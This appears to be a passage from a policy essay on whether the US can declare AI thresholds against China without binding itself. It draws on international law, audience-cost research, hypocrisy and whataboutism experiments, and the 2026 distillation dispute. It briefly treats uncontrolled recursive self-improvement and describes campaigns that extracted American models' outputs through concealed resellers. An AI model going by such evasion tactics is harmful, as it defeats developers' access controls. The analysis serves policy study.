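### Remler's argument from the party-state

A reason for the threshold exempts the United States only if it rests on a difference between the two countries, and Remler offers the most developed account of one. He accepts that any capable AI system without adequate safeguards carries some risks, but thinks the most significant ones come from the political system that builds and uses it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to make commercial advances available to the army. Practical obstacles slow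 that process, but no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a Communist Party request.

Remler therefore wants Washington to judge Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American models. A Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten Americans even if an American system were better. He thinks rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. An absolute standard is also easier to turn into a threshold, since it specifies something a system can or cannot do.

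Remler's own comparisons show, though, that without the premise about the party-state, the same standard would apply to American systems first. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, he finds that the Chinese models he examined could handle routine security tests but needed human guidance for complex attacks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks that a mid-level operator might perform. He also cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped American forces choose targets in Iran in 2026, in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. An analyst in Tehran who judged AI by absolute capability would rank the American models first.

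The case for exempting American labs therefore rests entirely on the premise about the party-state, which supports it in some respects. Chinese labs are legally compelled to obey the Party, while American developers publish more about their models and let outsiders test them. But the contrast also relies on American companies being independent of the government and subject to law, and that independence makes it hard for a president to stop a lab that is about to do something reckless. Their independence is also limited, as the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February showed.

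Remler largely sets aside uncontrolled autonomous behaviour because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. His reason could support a threshold on cyberattack or military use, but it gives little support to one on recursive self-improvement, where the fear is that nobody, including the Party, will be in control. To justify that threshold, Washington would have to cite loss of control or dominance, and either reason would also apply to its own labs.

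Remler does not recommend a threat either. Despite his report's title, he recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release, and that the State Department coordinate policy with a small group of allies. When he says the dangers require more aggressive tools, he means measures such as tighter export controls and investment restrictions.

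Beijing could make the same argument in reverse. Remler reports that in 2023 Chinese military commentators warned that Western AI systems, trained on data reflecting Western political values, could subtly influence their users. A Chinese official who thought American power was the real danger could set a threshold only for American labs, and would be no more inconsistent than an American official who set one only for Chinese labs. Neither official would be contradicting themselves, but a reason of this kind is nearly useless for persuading the other side because the two share no standard to argue over.

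### When does a public statement bind a state?

The case for consistency rests on argument, but a state can also legally bind itself by making a public statement, without a treaty or anyone else's agreement.

In 1973, in the leading case, New Zealand and Australia asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part. In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. A diplomatic note to New Zealand said that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand took for an escape clause. In July the president told a press conference that this round would be the last. In October the defence minister told reporters that there would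 be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

New Zealand's prime minister insisted that none of the French statements was an assurance. The International Court of Justice (1974) disagreed and held that the statements, taken together, bound France. It dismissed New Zealand's case because there was nothing left to decide.

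The judges based this on intention. A state that makes a public declaration intending to bind itself must act accordingly, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts or replies. But not every declaration creates a duty. The judges added that statements limiting a state's own freedom of action call for a "restrictive interpretation", meaning that if there is doubt about how much freedom a state has given up, its statement is read as giving up less.

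The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, turned the ruling into ten guiding principles in *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006). Under these, a declaration must be public and show a will to be bound, in clear and specific terms. It can be written or spoken. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make one because of their office, and other officials may be able to do so within their own fields.

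Suppose a president announced that the United States would disable any Chinese intelligence recursion. He would have the authority to bind the country, and he might be quite specific. But the declaration would not show an intention to be bound, because it would describe what he meant to do to China without limiting what the United States could do. If he added that a recursion was too dangerous for any country to attempt, he would be giving an opinion about what states ought to do, and a court reading the declaration restrictively would not treat that opinion as an American promise. To bind the United States, he would need to say something like "the United States will not begin a recursion".

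The declaration would not bind China either. Under the ninth of the International Law Commission's principles, a state cannot impose obligations on others by declaration unless they clearly accept them. A bare threat therefore creates no duty for the state that makes it or the state that hears it.

The remarks Trump and Scott Bessent made in November about an understanding with Xi come closer to a promise, but they also fall short because they are vague. Trump did not say what conduct his "joint guardrails" would cover, and Bessent gave two versions of the rule on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent is also the Treasury secretary, and command of the armed forces is outside his field. Speaking informally to reporters is not an obstacle, since France bound itself partly through press conferences.

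The existence of a US–China dialogue might count against finding a binding promise as well. In 1986 the Court considered an interview in which Mali's president had said that his government would accept a commission's ruling on a disputed border, even if the line ran through Mali's capital, Bamako. The judges found no legal undertaking. They reasoned that France in 1974 could make its intentions known to the whole world only by declaring them, whereas Mali and its neighbour could have signed a formal, reciprocal agreement. Washington and Beijing could also sign one, so a court might ask why they had not.

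Even explicit pledges of restraint can be legally weak. In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers made statements about not using nuclear weapons against countries without them. Those countries doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission remarked that the wording justified their doubts.

A well-drafted pledge could still bind the United States, whether it promised not to begin a recursion or, as Mazarr suggests, not to attack Chinese projects. The United States could set conditions, for example that the pledge would lapse if another state began a recursion, because the Commission's principles give weight to any terms on withdrawal in the declaration itself. Without such terms, the United States could not revoke the pledge arbitrarily, and a court would consider how far other states had relied on it and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed.

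The duty would probably be narrow. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the 1974 case, but the Court refused because that case dealt only with atmospheric tests. By the same logic, a pledge against "fully autonomous" AI research would probably not cover a lab that kept a few people in the loop.

### Could reliance create a duty?

Under the doctrine of estoppel, a state that never meant to bind itself can sometimes lose the right to change its position. This can happen when it makes a clear and consistent representation, another state relies on that representation in good faith, and going back on it would cause harm. In a 1962 case, the Court held that Thailand could not dispute a map of its border with Cambodia after accepting it for decades, a ruling that many lawyers regard as an application of estoppel.

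Chinese lawyers could try a similar argument if Washington condemned recursion for years and an American lab then started it. They would need to show that China had held back because it believed the United States would hold back too. A threat makes this hard to prove, because if Chinese labs stopped for fear of sabotage, they were relying on American hostility, which a recursion in California would not contradict. Reliance would be easier to show if American officials had privately told Beijing that their own labs would respect the same limit.

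No court is likely to rule on whether a threshold binds the state that declared it. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, and the People's Republic of China has never given one, so neither can take the other to the Court over a matter like this without the other's consent.

### The Charter's ban on threats

The law limits a declarer more directly by restricting the threat itself. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids both the use of force and the threat of it. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice explained that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using it in the circumstances described would be unlawful.

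A threat to bomb a datacentre would have to rest on self-defence, the main exception to the ban on force for a state acting alone. Article 51 of the Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend it to attacks that are about to happen, usually citing an 1841 letter in which the American secretary of state Daniel Webster required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Training an AI system is not an armed attack, and a rival that expected a recursion to take months would have time for deliberation. The act-of-war argument is meant to bring such training within the right of self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that norms "should shift", which concedes that they have not yet shifted.

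The comparison between MAIM and American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had formally renounced nuclear weapons by joining it, so other states could accuse Iran of breaking its word, whatever they thought of the American air strikes. China has made no such promise about AI research.

Not every step on MAIM's escalation ladder is a use of force. Spying generally is not, and lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that corrupts a training run without physical damage counts as one. Such an attack could still violate the target's sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The attacker would then need a justification, and the two most obvious ones could make its own conduct relevant again.

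One is the law of countermeasures, which lets a state break an obligation to another state to make that state stop breaking the law. A countermeasure cannot involve force, and it must respond to an earlier wrong. Washington could therefore use this law to justify corrupting a Chinese training run only if China had broken a rule by starting it. No such rule exists today. If a treaty or general custom created one, it would also apply to American training runs, unless the United States had obtained an exemption.

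The other is necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. An American government whose own companies were racing towards recursion would struggle to deny that it had contributed to the race.

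Under the same commission's guidelines on declarations, a declaration is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as such a norm. So if an attack would be an act of aggression, a government would not make its threat more credible by declaring itself legally obliged to carry it out.

### The licence effect

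A threat may create no duty for the declaring state but still expose it through the licence effect, by giving other states a right to copy the threat. The International Law Commission describes a clear example unrelated to war. In September 1945 President Truman proclaimed that the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast belonged to the United States, and other countries responded with comparable claims. By 1958 the principle was in a multilateral convention, and the International Court of Justice later treated Truman's proclamation as the starting point of continental shelf law.

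Some states that copied Truman claimed more than he had. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed waters out to 200 nautical miles. Washington protested, but it could not control how far other states took the practice it had started.

A claimed right to use force early is more dangerous for other states to share. President George W. Bush's September 2002 National Security Strategy argued that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction had made it too risky to wait for an attack. It endorsed anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the enemy's attack. Officials called this pre-emption, although the word usually refers to stopping an attack that is about to begin. Acting against a danger that may develop later is prevention, which would include sabotaging an AI project because of what it might lead to.

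The strategy was written with the risk of imitation in mind. It said that nations should not use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, and it aimed the doctrine mainly at terrorists and "rogue states", defined partly by how those governments treated their own people. Basing the argument on the rival's regime was supposed to limit the right to responsible states.

Henry Kissinger, who thought there was a strong case for acting against Iraq, warned in August 2002 that giving every nation a right to pre-empt threats it defined for itself served nobody's interest. Two years later a UN panel on global security rejected unilateral preventive force, writing that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." Limiting the targets to rogue states did not answer this objection, because each government would decide which states were rogues.

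Others did take up the language. On 11 September 2002, shortly before the strategy appeared, Putin threatened strikes on Chechen fighters in Georgia, citing self-defence. A North Korean official told a British newspaper in early 2003 that pre-emptive attacks were not the exclusive right of the United States. That April, India's foreign minister said his country had a better case for pre-emptive action against Pakistan than Washington had against Iraq.

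This shows that governments borrowed the American justification, but not that they acted because of it. Russia had its own reasons for threatening Georgia, and India did not attack. In 2002 and 2003, the justification mostly made it harder for Washington to object to what other governments said.

AI differs because the United States could itself be the target. In 2002 few countries could have carried out a preventive attack on the United States and survived the response, so the licence was useful to other states mainly against weaker neighbours. China, however, could plausibly sabotage American AI projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most labs is remarkably lax. Since American companies are closer to a recursion, a right to stop the first state that attempts one would, as things stand, apply to them first.

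Supporters of MAIM can answer that an American declaration would change little, because a Chinese government that feared for its survival would act with or without a precedent. They are right that no precedent would restrain a leadership that really believed it was about to lose everything. But a government would probably decide to corrupt a training run or damage a power supply much earlier, when the danger was uncertain and the reaction of other governments still mattered. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that as states come to accept sabotage for self-preservation, governments will find it easier to justify at home and abroad. That would apply to China as much as to the United States.

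MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI calls the sample limited, and players who know that a game will end in an afternoon may take more risks than officials would. Still, a shared licence is more likely to lead to a steady exchange of small attacks than to one large attack. The United States has more to hit but would also have more left after each attack, since one estimate that Remler cites puts its computing capacity at over ten times China's if exports of advanced chips stay blocked.

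## What does it cost a state to be called a hypocrite?

A president who declared a threshold against China would probably not bind the United States in law, but he could still suffer politically for what happened afterwards. If Washington threatened to disable any Chinese intelligence recursion and then let one run, it would risk an audience cost, which a leader incurs by failing to carry out a public threat. Letting an American lab begin its own would risk a hypocrisy cost, which a government incurs by doing what it has forbidden others to do.

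### How an empty threat can bind a leader

The theory of audience costs comes from a 1994 article by the political scientist James Fearon. In a crisis, a leader gains by seeming more willing to fight than he is, so his rival has little reason to believe a threat he could abandon without penalty. Fearon argued that voters penalize a leader who backs down from a public threat, because they have watched him commit the country. As Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Fearon kept this penalty separate from the loss of whatever was in dispute. A leader suffers that loss even if he gives way without having made a threat, and the audience cost is the additional penalty for having made one.

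Suppose a president thinks sabotaging a Chinese datacentre would leave him 10 points worse off than letting the project continue. He will leave it alone if he has said nothing, but if he has publicly threatened sabotage and expects to lose 15 points by backing down, sabotage becomes the smaller loss. If the Chinese government understood this, it would believe him and might stop the project. But if it had also made a public commitment, the two governments could end up fighting over a project that neither had thought worth a war.

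In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished between "tying hands" and "sinking costs". A leader ties his hands by making a statement that will hurt him only if he later fails to act. He sinks costs by spending something at the start that he cannot recover, such as money for mobilising troops. Having spent the money does not make fighting more attractive to him, but it shows a rival that he cares enough to spend it. A declared threshold would tie a president's hands. Pausing an American training run would sink costs, because the lab could not recover the lost months. The pause would also be some evidence that officials believed their own warning.

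If a rival crosses the line and the leader does nothing, voters impose the audience cost through lower approval and then at an election. The penalty is therefore weak for a president in his last term, such as Trump. The theory also mostly concerns threats made during a crisis, whereas a declared AI threshold would be a standing policy. It would perhaps be years old by the time a rival crossed it, and the president might have inherited it from a political opponent.

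### What voters punish

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making threats they may not carry out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, instead asked 1,127 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country sent its army to take over another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty was larger when he escalated further before backing down. *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, based on a survey of 2,235 people, reports similar costs, though their size varied.

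A penalty for backing down makes a threat believable only if it exceeds the penalty for fighting, and Tomz did not measure the penalty for fighting. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck did so in two large experiments, reported in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), by recording presidential approval after every possible outcome, including war. This matters for an AI threshold because an attack on Chinese infrastructure could start a war that voters would dislike more than a broken threat.

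Tomz's comparison also mixes two things that people might dislike. A president who backs down has both threatened force and broken his word, while the president who stayed out did neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two by adding a president who made the threat and carried it out. If people rate him below the one who stayed out, they are punishing threats and force, a penalty Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. They concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the reaction varies a lot with a leader's supporters. Hawks tend to worry that breaking a threat will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry as much about the damage from belligerence. A president with dovish supporters could therefore lose support as soon as he announced an AI threshold.

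Nomikos (2019) goes further in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*. He and Nicholas Sambanis gave some Americans the standard story with a foreign leader in place of the president. If people punish bluffing because it harms their own country's reputation, they should not mind a foreign leader's bluff, but respondents disapproved of him too. Nomikos and Sambanis think respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, and that much of the apparent audience cost is a judgement of competence. In their experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. On this view, a president who declared a threshold and then let a Chinese recursion proceed would lose approval only if voters thought sabotage would have worked and wanted him to try it.

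In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) asked whether people react to a broken international trade agreement or to the policy that breaks it, and found that those with strong views on trade cared much less about the breach. People with firm opinions about AI or China might likewise forgive a president for ignoring his own declaration if they like the result.

None of these experiments covers a leader who breaks a limit on his own conduct. The closest is in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy et al., 2015), which found that the public punishes a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, though less than one who threatens to enter and then backs out. If the same held for AI, a president would lose more public support by ignoring a Chinese recursion than by permitting an American one he had promised to prevent. The comparison is loose, because the president in the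 experiment had not forbidden anyone else to send troops.

### Do real leaders pay?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it anyway, and then punished him for not following through, which would have been the most telling evidence. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they considered the clearest ultimatum, the public did not punish the leader who backed down. Voters who did punish a retreat had usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, so it is difficult to tell whether they objected to him breaking his word or to the soft policy.

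Snyder and Borghard also argue that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to prevent them from backing down. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no case in which a threat committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" and leave the details open. When they wanted to back down, they said that the rival's action was not the kind they had meant, or that some minor gesture had already fulfilled the threat. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that Soviet fighter aircraft were not on their way there.

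An AI threshold would make this kind of escape easy. There is no agreed test for full research autonomy, so a president who did not want to attack could say that the Chinese lab still had people directing the work. An explicit threshold would be harder to evade. Experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in 2023 found that people punish leaders more for backing down from explicit nuclear threats than from ambiguous ones, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems. A vaguer declaration is easier to abandon, and rivals would know this.

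The sceptics' case is not conclusive. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates each country's audience costs from its conduct in real disputes, using a mathematical model in which two states repeatedly decide whether to escalate. In the model, higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because the rival expects it to stand firm and may back down. The estimates depend on the model's assumption that both governments understand these costs. Snyder and Borghard doubt this assumption, arguing that authoritarian leaders do not see democratic politics as the theory requires, and may explain a threat by the balance of power or the other side's character.

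### Shaming a state with its own principles

Audience costs push a government towards carrying out its threat, while rhetorical entrapment could push it towards obeying its own rule. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used this second idea in 2001 to explain why the European Union agreed to admit the countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Several members expected to lose money or influence from enlargement. But western European governments had spent decades describing their community as a home for all of Europe's liberal democracies. Once the former communist countries had become democracies, they and their supporters inside the Union quoted those statements back. Opponents could not publicly reject the candidates without contradicting what they had said the Union was for, so they moved towards accepting them.

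In Schimmelfennig's mechanism, a state declares a principle to win support, another state shows that the principle covers an inconvenient case, and the first state then has to comply or lose standing with people whose opinion it values. Fellow members of its community impose this loss in open argument, when the state has to decide.

Such pressure depends on an audience that shares the principle. Washington and Beijing do not belong to a community like the European Union, and an American president is unlikely to stop a lab because Chinese diplomats have quoted him. Allies have more influence, particularly if he needs them. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment that chip factories depend on, and Washington relies on both governments to restrict its sale to China. If the president had justified those restrictions by the danger of an intelligence recursion, officials in The Hague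 or Tokyo could ask why an American lab was attempting one. They would have the most influence just before renewing the restrictions. They could not make this argument if he had cited only the need to keep the American lead.

### Why others often tolerate hypocrisy in a dominant power

Hypocrisy can harm a state even if nobody persuades it to change. Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asks why a state with far more power than any other so often fails to get its way. She argues that ruling by force alone takes a lot of resources, so a dominant state tries to get others to accept its power as legitimate. It proclaims general principles and builds institutions around them, and sooner or later its interests conflict with those principles. Unrestrained hypocrisy makes its power look less legitimate, but moderate hypocrisy works like good manners,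 letting a state honour an ideal it cannot always follow.

Other governments have reasons to overlook American hypocrisy. Farrell and Finnemore's *Foreign Affairs* essay, reproduced in Farrell (2013), *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, gives several. Allies benefit from the order that the United States maintains and do not want to push Washington towards naked self-interest. Washington can also punish critics, for instance by downgrading trade relations, so friendly governments tend to complain in private. Rivals complain in public but rarely have cleaner records. In the essay's example, the United States suffered few consequences for coercing some countries into giving up nuclear ambitions while tacitly accepting Israel's arsenal and signing a civilian nuclear deal with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

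The essay appeared a few months after Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, gave journalists many secret files on American surveillance. American officials had been preparing a public campaign against Chinese hacking that would begin with threats and might end in criminal charges. Chinese officials knew that the Americans were hacking China too, but had avoided saying so directly to protect the relationship. Snowden's files showed that American agencies had broken into the networks of the Chinese military, Chinese mobile phone companies and the country's most prestigious university. Experts had assumed as much, but now anyone could cite American documents. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said the affair had revealed America's "hypocritical conduct". Farrell and Finnemore argue that Beijing had little choice but to speak out, because others would have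 taken its silence for weakness.

Farrell and Finnemore concluded that Washington had to abandon its campaign and that the era of easy hypocrisy was over. American officials tried to distinguish stealing commercial secrets from spying on military targets, but Farrell and Finnemore expected nobody to listen. That judgement was premature. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed not to support the theft of commercial secrets, adopting the distinction Washington had wanted.

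Michael Cohen of the Century Foundation, a think tank, objected at the time that the disclosures would have no lasting effect. In an exchange reproduced in *More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell 2014), he points out that the Iraq war and the torture of prisoners had not broken a single major alliance. He quotes Robert Gates, the former defence secretary, who said that governments deal with the United States "most because they need us". Farrell and Finnemore replied that public anger could force leaders to respond even when they would rather not. Their main example was Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, who cooled relations after learning that the NSA had spied on the state oil company. Her government also proposed to keep Brazilians' data in the country.

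Later events supported both sides. Brazil's congress dropped the data requirement in 2014, and Rousseff visited Washington the following year. But in October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, in a case that Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had brought because of Snowden's disclosures. Governments that needed the United States forgave it, while a court and a private citizen penalized it in a way that their own leaders would have preferred to avoid.

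Daniel Drezner, an American scholar of international politics, has since written in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics* that Farrell and Finnemore exaggerated. He thinks American officials recover from charges of hypocrisy partly because they sincerely believe their country learns from its mistakes, and partly because other great powers offer something worse. He does think hypocrisy hurt Washington in the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Washington's strongest argument was that no state may annex territory by force, but it had recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's of Western Sahara in 2020. Many governments in the global South declined to take a side on Ukraine. Their reasons went well beyond American double standards, so nobody can say how much support Washington lost because of the recognitions. These governments withheld help but did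 not punish Washington, and allies would probably respond to a broken AI threshold in the same way.

A government can avoid being called a hypocrite by not professing any principle. Farrell and Finnemore, in *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, complain that Trump is too crude to use hypocrisy well. A president who says openly that he wants America to dominate AI does not contradict himself when American labs race ahead. But he gives other countries no reason to help him stop China, except their dependence on the United States.

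### Does "what about you?" work?

Whataboutism is answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own conduct. A human rights group that shames a government wants it to behave better, whereas a government that replies "you do it too" wants its critic to stop criticizing it. China would have an obvious use for the tactic if Washington threatened it over research that American labs were also doing.

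Political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested the tactic on 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Each person read two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government had secretly given 60 million dollars to a candidate in a French election. In the other, a foreign government was mistreating refugees. In both, the United States criticised the offender, randomly assigned as Russia, Turkey or Germany, and promised to punish it. The accused government then gave no comment, denied the charge, or accused the United States of double standards. The table shows how Americans' views changed compared with "no comment".

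| Reply from the accused government | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| The US does the same thing now | Down 18 points | Down 10 points |
| The US did the same thing decades ago | Down 13 points | Down 9 points |
| The US has done something unrelated (torture) | Down 7 points | No significant change |

A reply from Germany was no more effective than one from Russia, which suggests that people were reacting to the fact about their own country and not to who raised it. Doubt that Washington meant what it said accounted for nearly a third of the fall in approval, which was most of what Chow and Levin could explain. Only about 5 percent came from people deciding that the two countries were morally equivalent.

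A January 2022 survey of another 3,200 Americans included US government replies to the charge of hypocrisy. On refugees, two replies helped. Citing America's wider record of taking in refugees reduced the damage to approval by eight points, and admitting the problem and claiming to have dealt with it reduced it by eleven. On election interference, dismissing the charge, admitting fault, or saying that American interference served democracy made no measurable difference.

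Remler's argument from the party-state has the same form as the failed appeal to democracy. So does the argument in Jeane Kirkpatrick's Cold War essay "Dictatorships & Double Standards", which defended backing friendly autocrats against communist ones. A 2024 commentary in War on the Rocks treats the essay as perhaps the best-known attempt to justify American hypocrisy. Americans might find this kind of argument more convincing about AI than about elections, since they can point to specific Chinese laws. But AI competition is closer to election interference than to refugees, because it is a matter of national security. Admitting fault and claiming reform worked best for refugees. To give that answer on AI, Washington would have to show that it had done something about its own labs.

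The experiments probably overstate how well the tactic would work over AI. In each story, independent fact-checkers confirmed what the foreign government said about the United States. Fact-checkers could not confirm that an American lab had crossed the same threshold as a Chinese one while the two labs measure automation differently. The stories also involved threats of sanctions, not sabotage. Support for sabotage might start lower and fall further, or people might overlook the hypocrisy if they thought the danger was great enough.

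Critics of great powers sometimes describe exposing hypocrisy as a "weapon of the weak", a phrase that *The Limitations of Hypocrisy as a Strategy of Critique in International Politics* takes up. Accusing a rival of hypocrisy has a drawback for a state that is itself trying to catch up. If Beijing accused Washington of breaking a good rule against recursion, other governments would ask whether Chinese labs obeyed it. Beijing could avoid the question by saying only that Washington had no standing to complain, but that would weaken the rule and leave nobody bound by it.

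### When both costs fall on the same state

Suppose Washington declares that it will stop any Chinese recursion. An American lab then begins one in March, and a Chinese lab begins one in June. If the president sabotages the Chinese lab, he attacks another country for doing what his own has been doing for three months, and the hypocrisy cost rises. If he does nothing, he breaks his threat and faces the audience cost. He could have avoided both costs only by stopping the American lab in March.

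The two costs need not simply add up. Chow and Levin's respondents became less willing to punish a foreign government once they learned that their own did the same thing, so fewer of them would blame a president for holding back. He would also have an excuse, and Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments Snyder and Borghard describe, found that audience costs shrink dramatically when a president can point to new information that made backing down sensible. Chinese officials could anticipate this. Once an American lab crossed the threshold, they would have reason to think that Washington would find it harder to attack and easier to back down, so the threat would deter them less.

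Hawkish voters might react differently. Those who think America must win and China must lose see no inconsistency in the United States pursuing recursive self-improvement while wrecking China's attempt at it, and they would still punish a president who failed to act against China. A president who depended on such voters could be bound to attack China but not to restrain anyone at home.

### Judging projects that nobody can see

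Voters can punish a leader for a broken threat only if they know that the rival crossed the line and that the leader did nothing. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs therefore depend on a free press. Reporters can see an army cross a border, but a recursion would take place inside a company's computers. American intelligence agencies might be the only ones outside China to know about it, and the president would decide what they disclosed. If he responded by secretly corrupting a Chinese training run, he would have kept his word, but voters who learned only of the recursion would think he had broken it.

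The audience would also be small. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* argues that on obscure issues the audience shrinks to interest groups and the few members of the public who follow the subject. In a dispute over what counts as research autonomy, that audience would include the AI companies, their investors and officials who want a harder line on China. Many of them would object to a limit on American labs, and few would punish a president for failing to impose one.

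Hypocrisy is easier to detect in AI than it was in spying before Snowden, because American labs publish some of the evidence themselves, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Evidence of whether a lab has crossed a threshold is harder to get, as METR's redacted assessment shows. A leak of that evidence could force foreign governments to respond to what specialists had already suspected, as Snowden's documents did.

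Officials may react much as the public does when they have the same information. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries including China and Russia, defends using ordinary people to study AI in national security, partly because officials do not yet have decades of experience with it. Other studies have found that the public and political elites respond similarly to experimental treatments. But this supports applying the surveys to officials only when they know what the public knows, and a government judging a rival's secret project would have intelligence reports that the public had never seen. Nearly all the evidence on whataboutism also comes from the United States. Chow lists studies of third countries' publics and of Chinese attitudes as still in progress, although the harm to the United States from being called a hypocrite would depend mostly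 on how those people reacted.

Chinese officials would probably also judge an American lapse more harshly than Americans would. Snyder and Borghard cite the political psychologist Robert Jervis, who found that people tend to overestimate how unified an opposing government is and to attribute its actions to its intentions, overlooking the constraints on it. If an American company began a recursion after Washington had declared one intolerable, the president might truthfully say that he had no legal power to stop it. Officials in Beijing, who could stop a Chinese company with a phone call, would likely conclude that he had wanted it to happen.

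## How did Beijing answer American calls for limits in 2026?

No government has yet declared an AI threshold against China, so there is no direct evidence of how Chinese officials would answer one. The nearest thing to a test came in the autumn of 2026. American security agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models, and four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down worldwide. Neither closely resembled a declared threshold, since the agencies threatened nobody and Amodei cannot commit the United States to anything. But Chinese ministries, newspapers and researchers did explain their objections to American proposals for limits, and those objections differed.

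### The quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's answers, usually those of a stronger model. Developers routinely do it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It causes trouble when the stronger model belongs to a competitor who has not agreed.

On 8 September America's NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes how the companies reached models that American labs do not offer in China. They used resellers called "transfer stations", which hide a customer's location, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies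 thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to its scale, its concealment and the breach of the labs' terms of use.

Some details of the accusation are wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek could still have distilled the older models on the list, but the mistake makes the accusation easier to dismiss.

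The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded the next day without discussing the evidence. She said she had not read the reports, credited China's progress to self-reliance and asked Washington to refrain from unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry was blunter, calling the claims groundless, saying that many AI companies use distillation, and accusing the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

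A month before the advisory, the Communist Party's English-language newspaper had already made a version of the "you do it too" reply, the kind that reduced support for an American government the most in Chow and Levin's experiments. The editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (China Daily, 2026) pointed out that the White House's voluntary August rulebook exempted Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from government safety testing. It concluded that American companies had considerable freedom to use and distil Chinese models while politicians in Washington called Chinese technology dangerous.

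This is a weak charge of identical conduct, because an exemption from safety testing does not show that an American company has distilled anything. A developer that publishes its model's files has also largely invited others to build on them, whereas American labs forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. Washington can therefore defend a complaint about taking without permission, but not one about distillation as such. It is harder to answer the editors' other point, that letting Chinese models through untested is odd if they endanger American security.

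### What Amodei asked for

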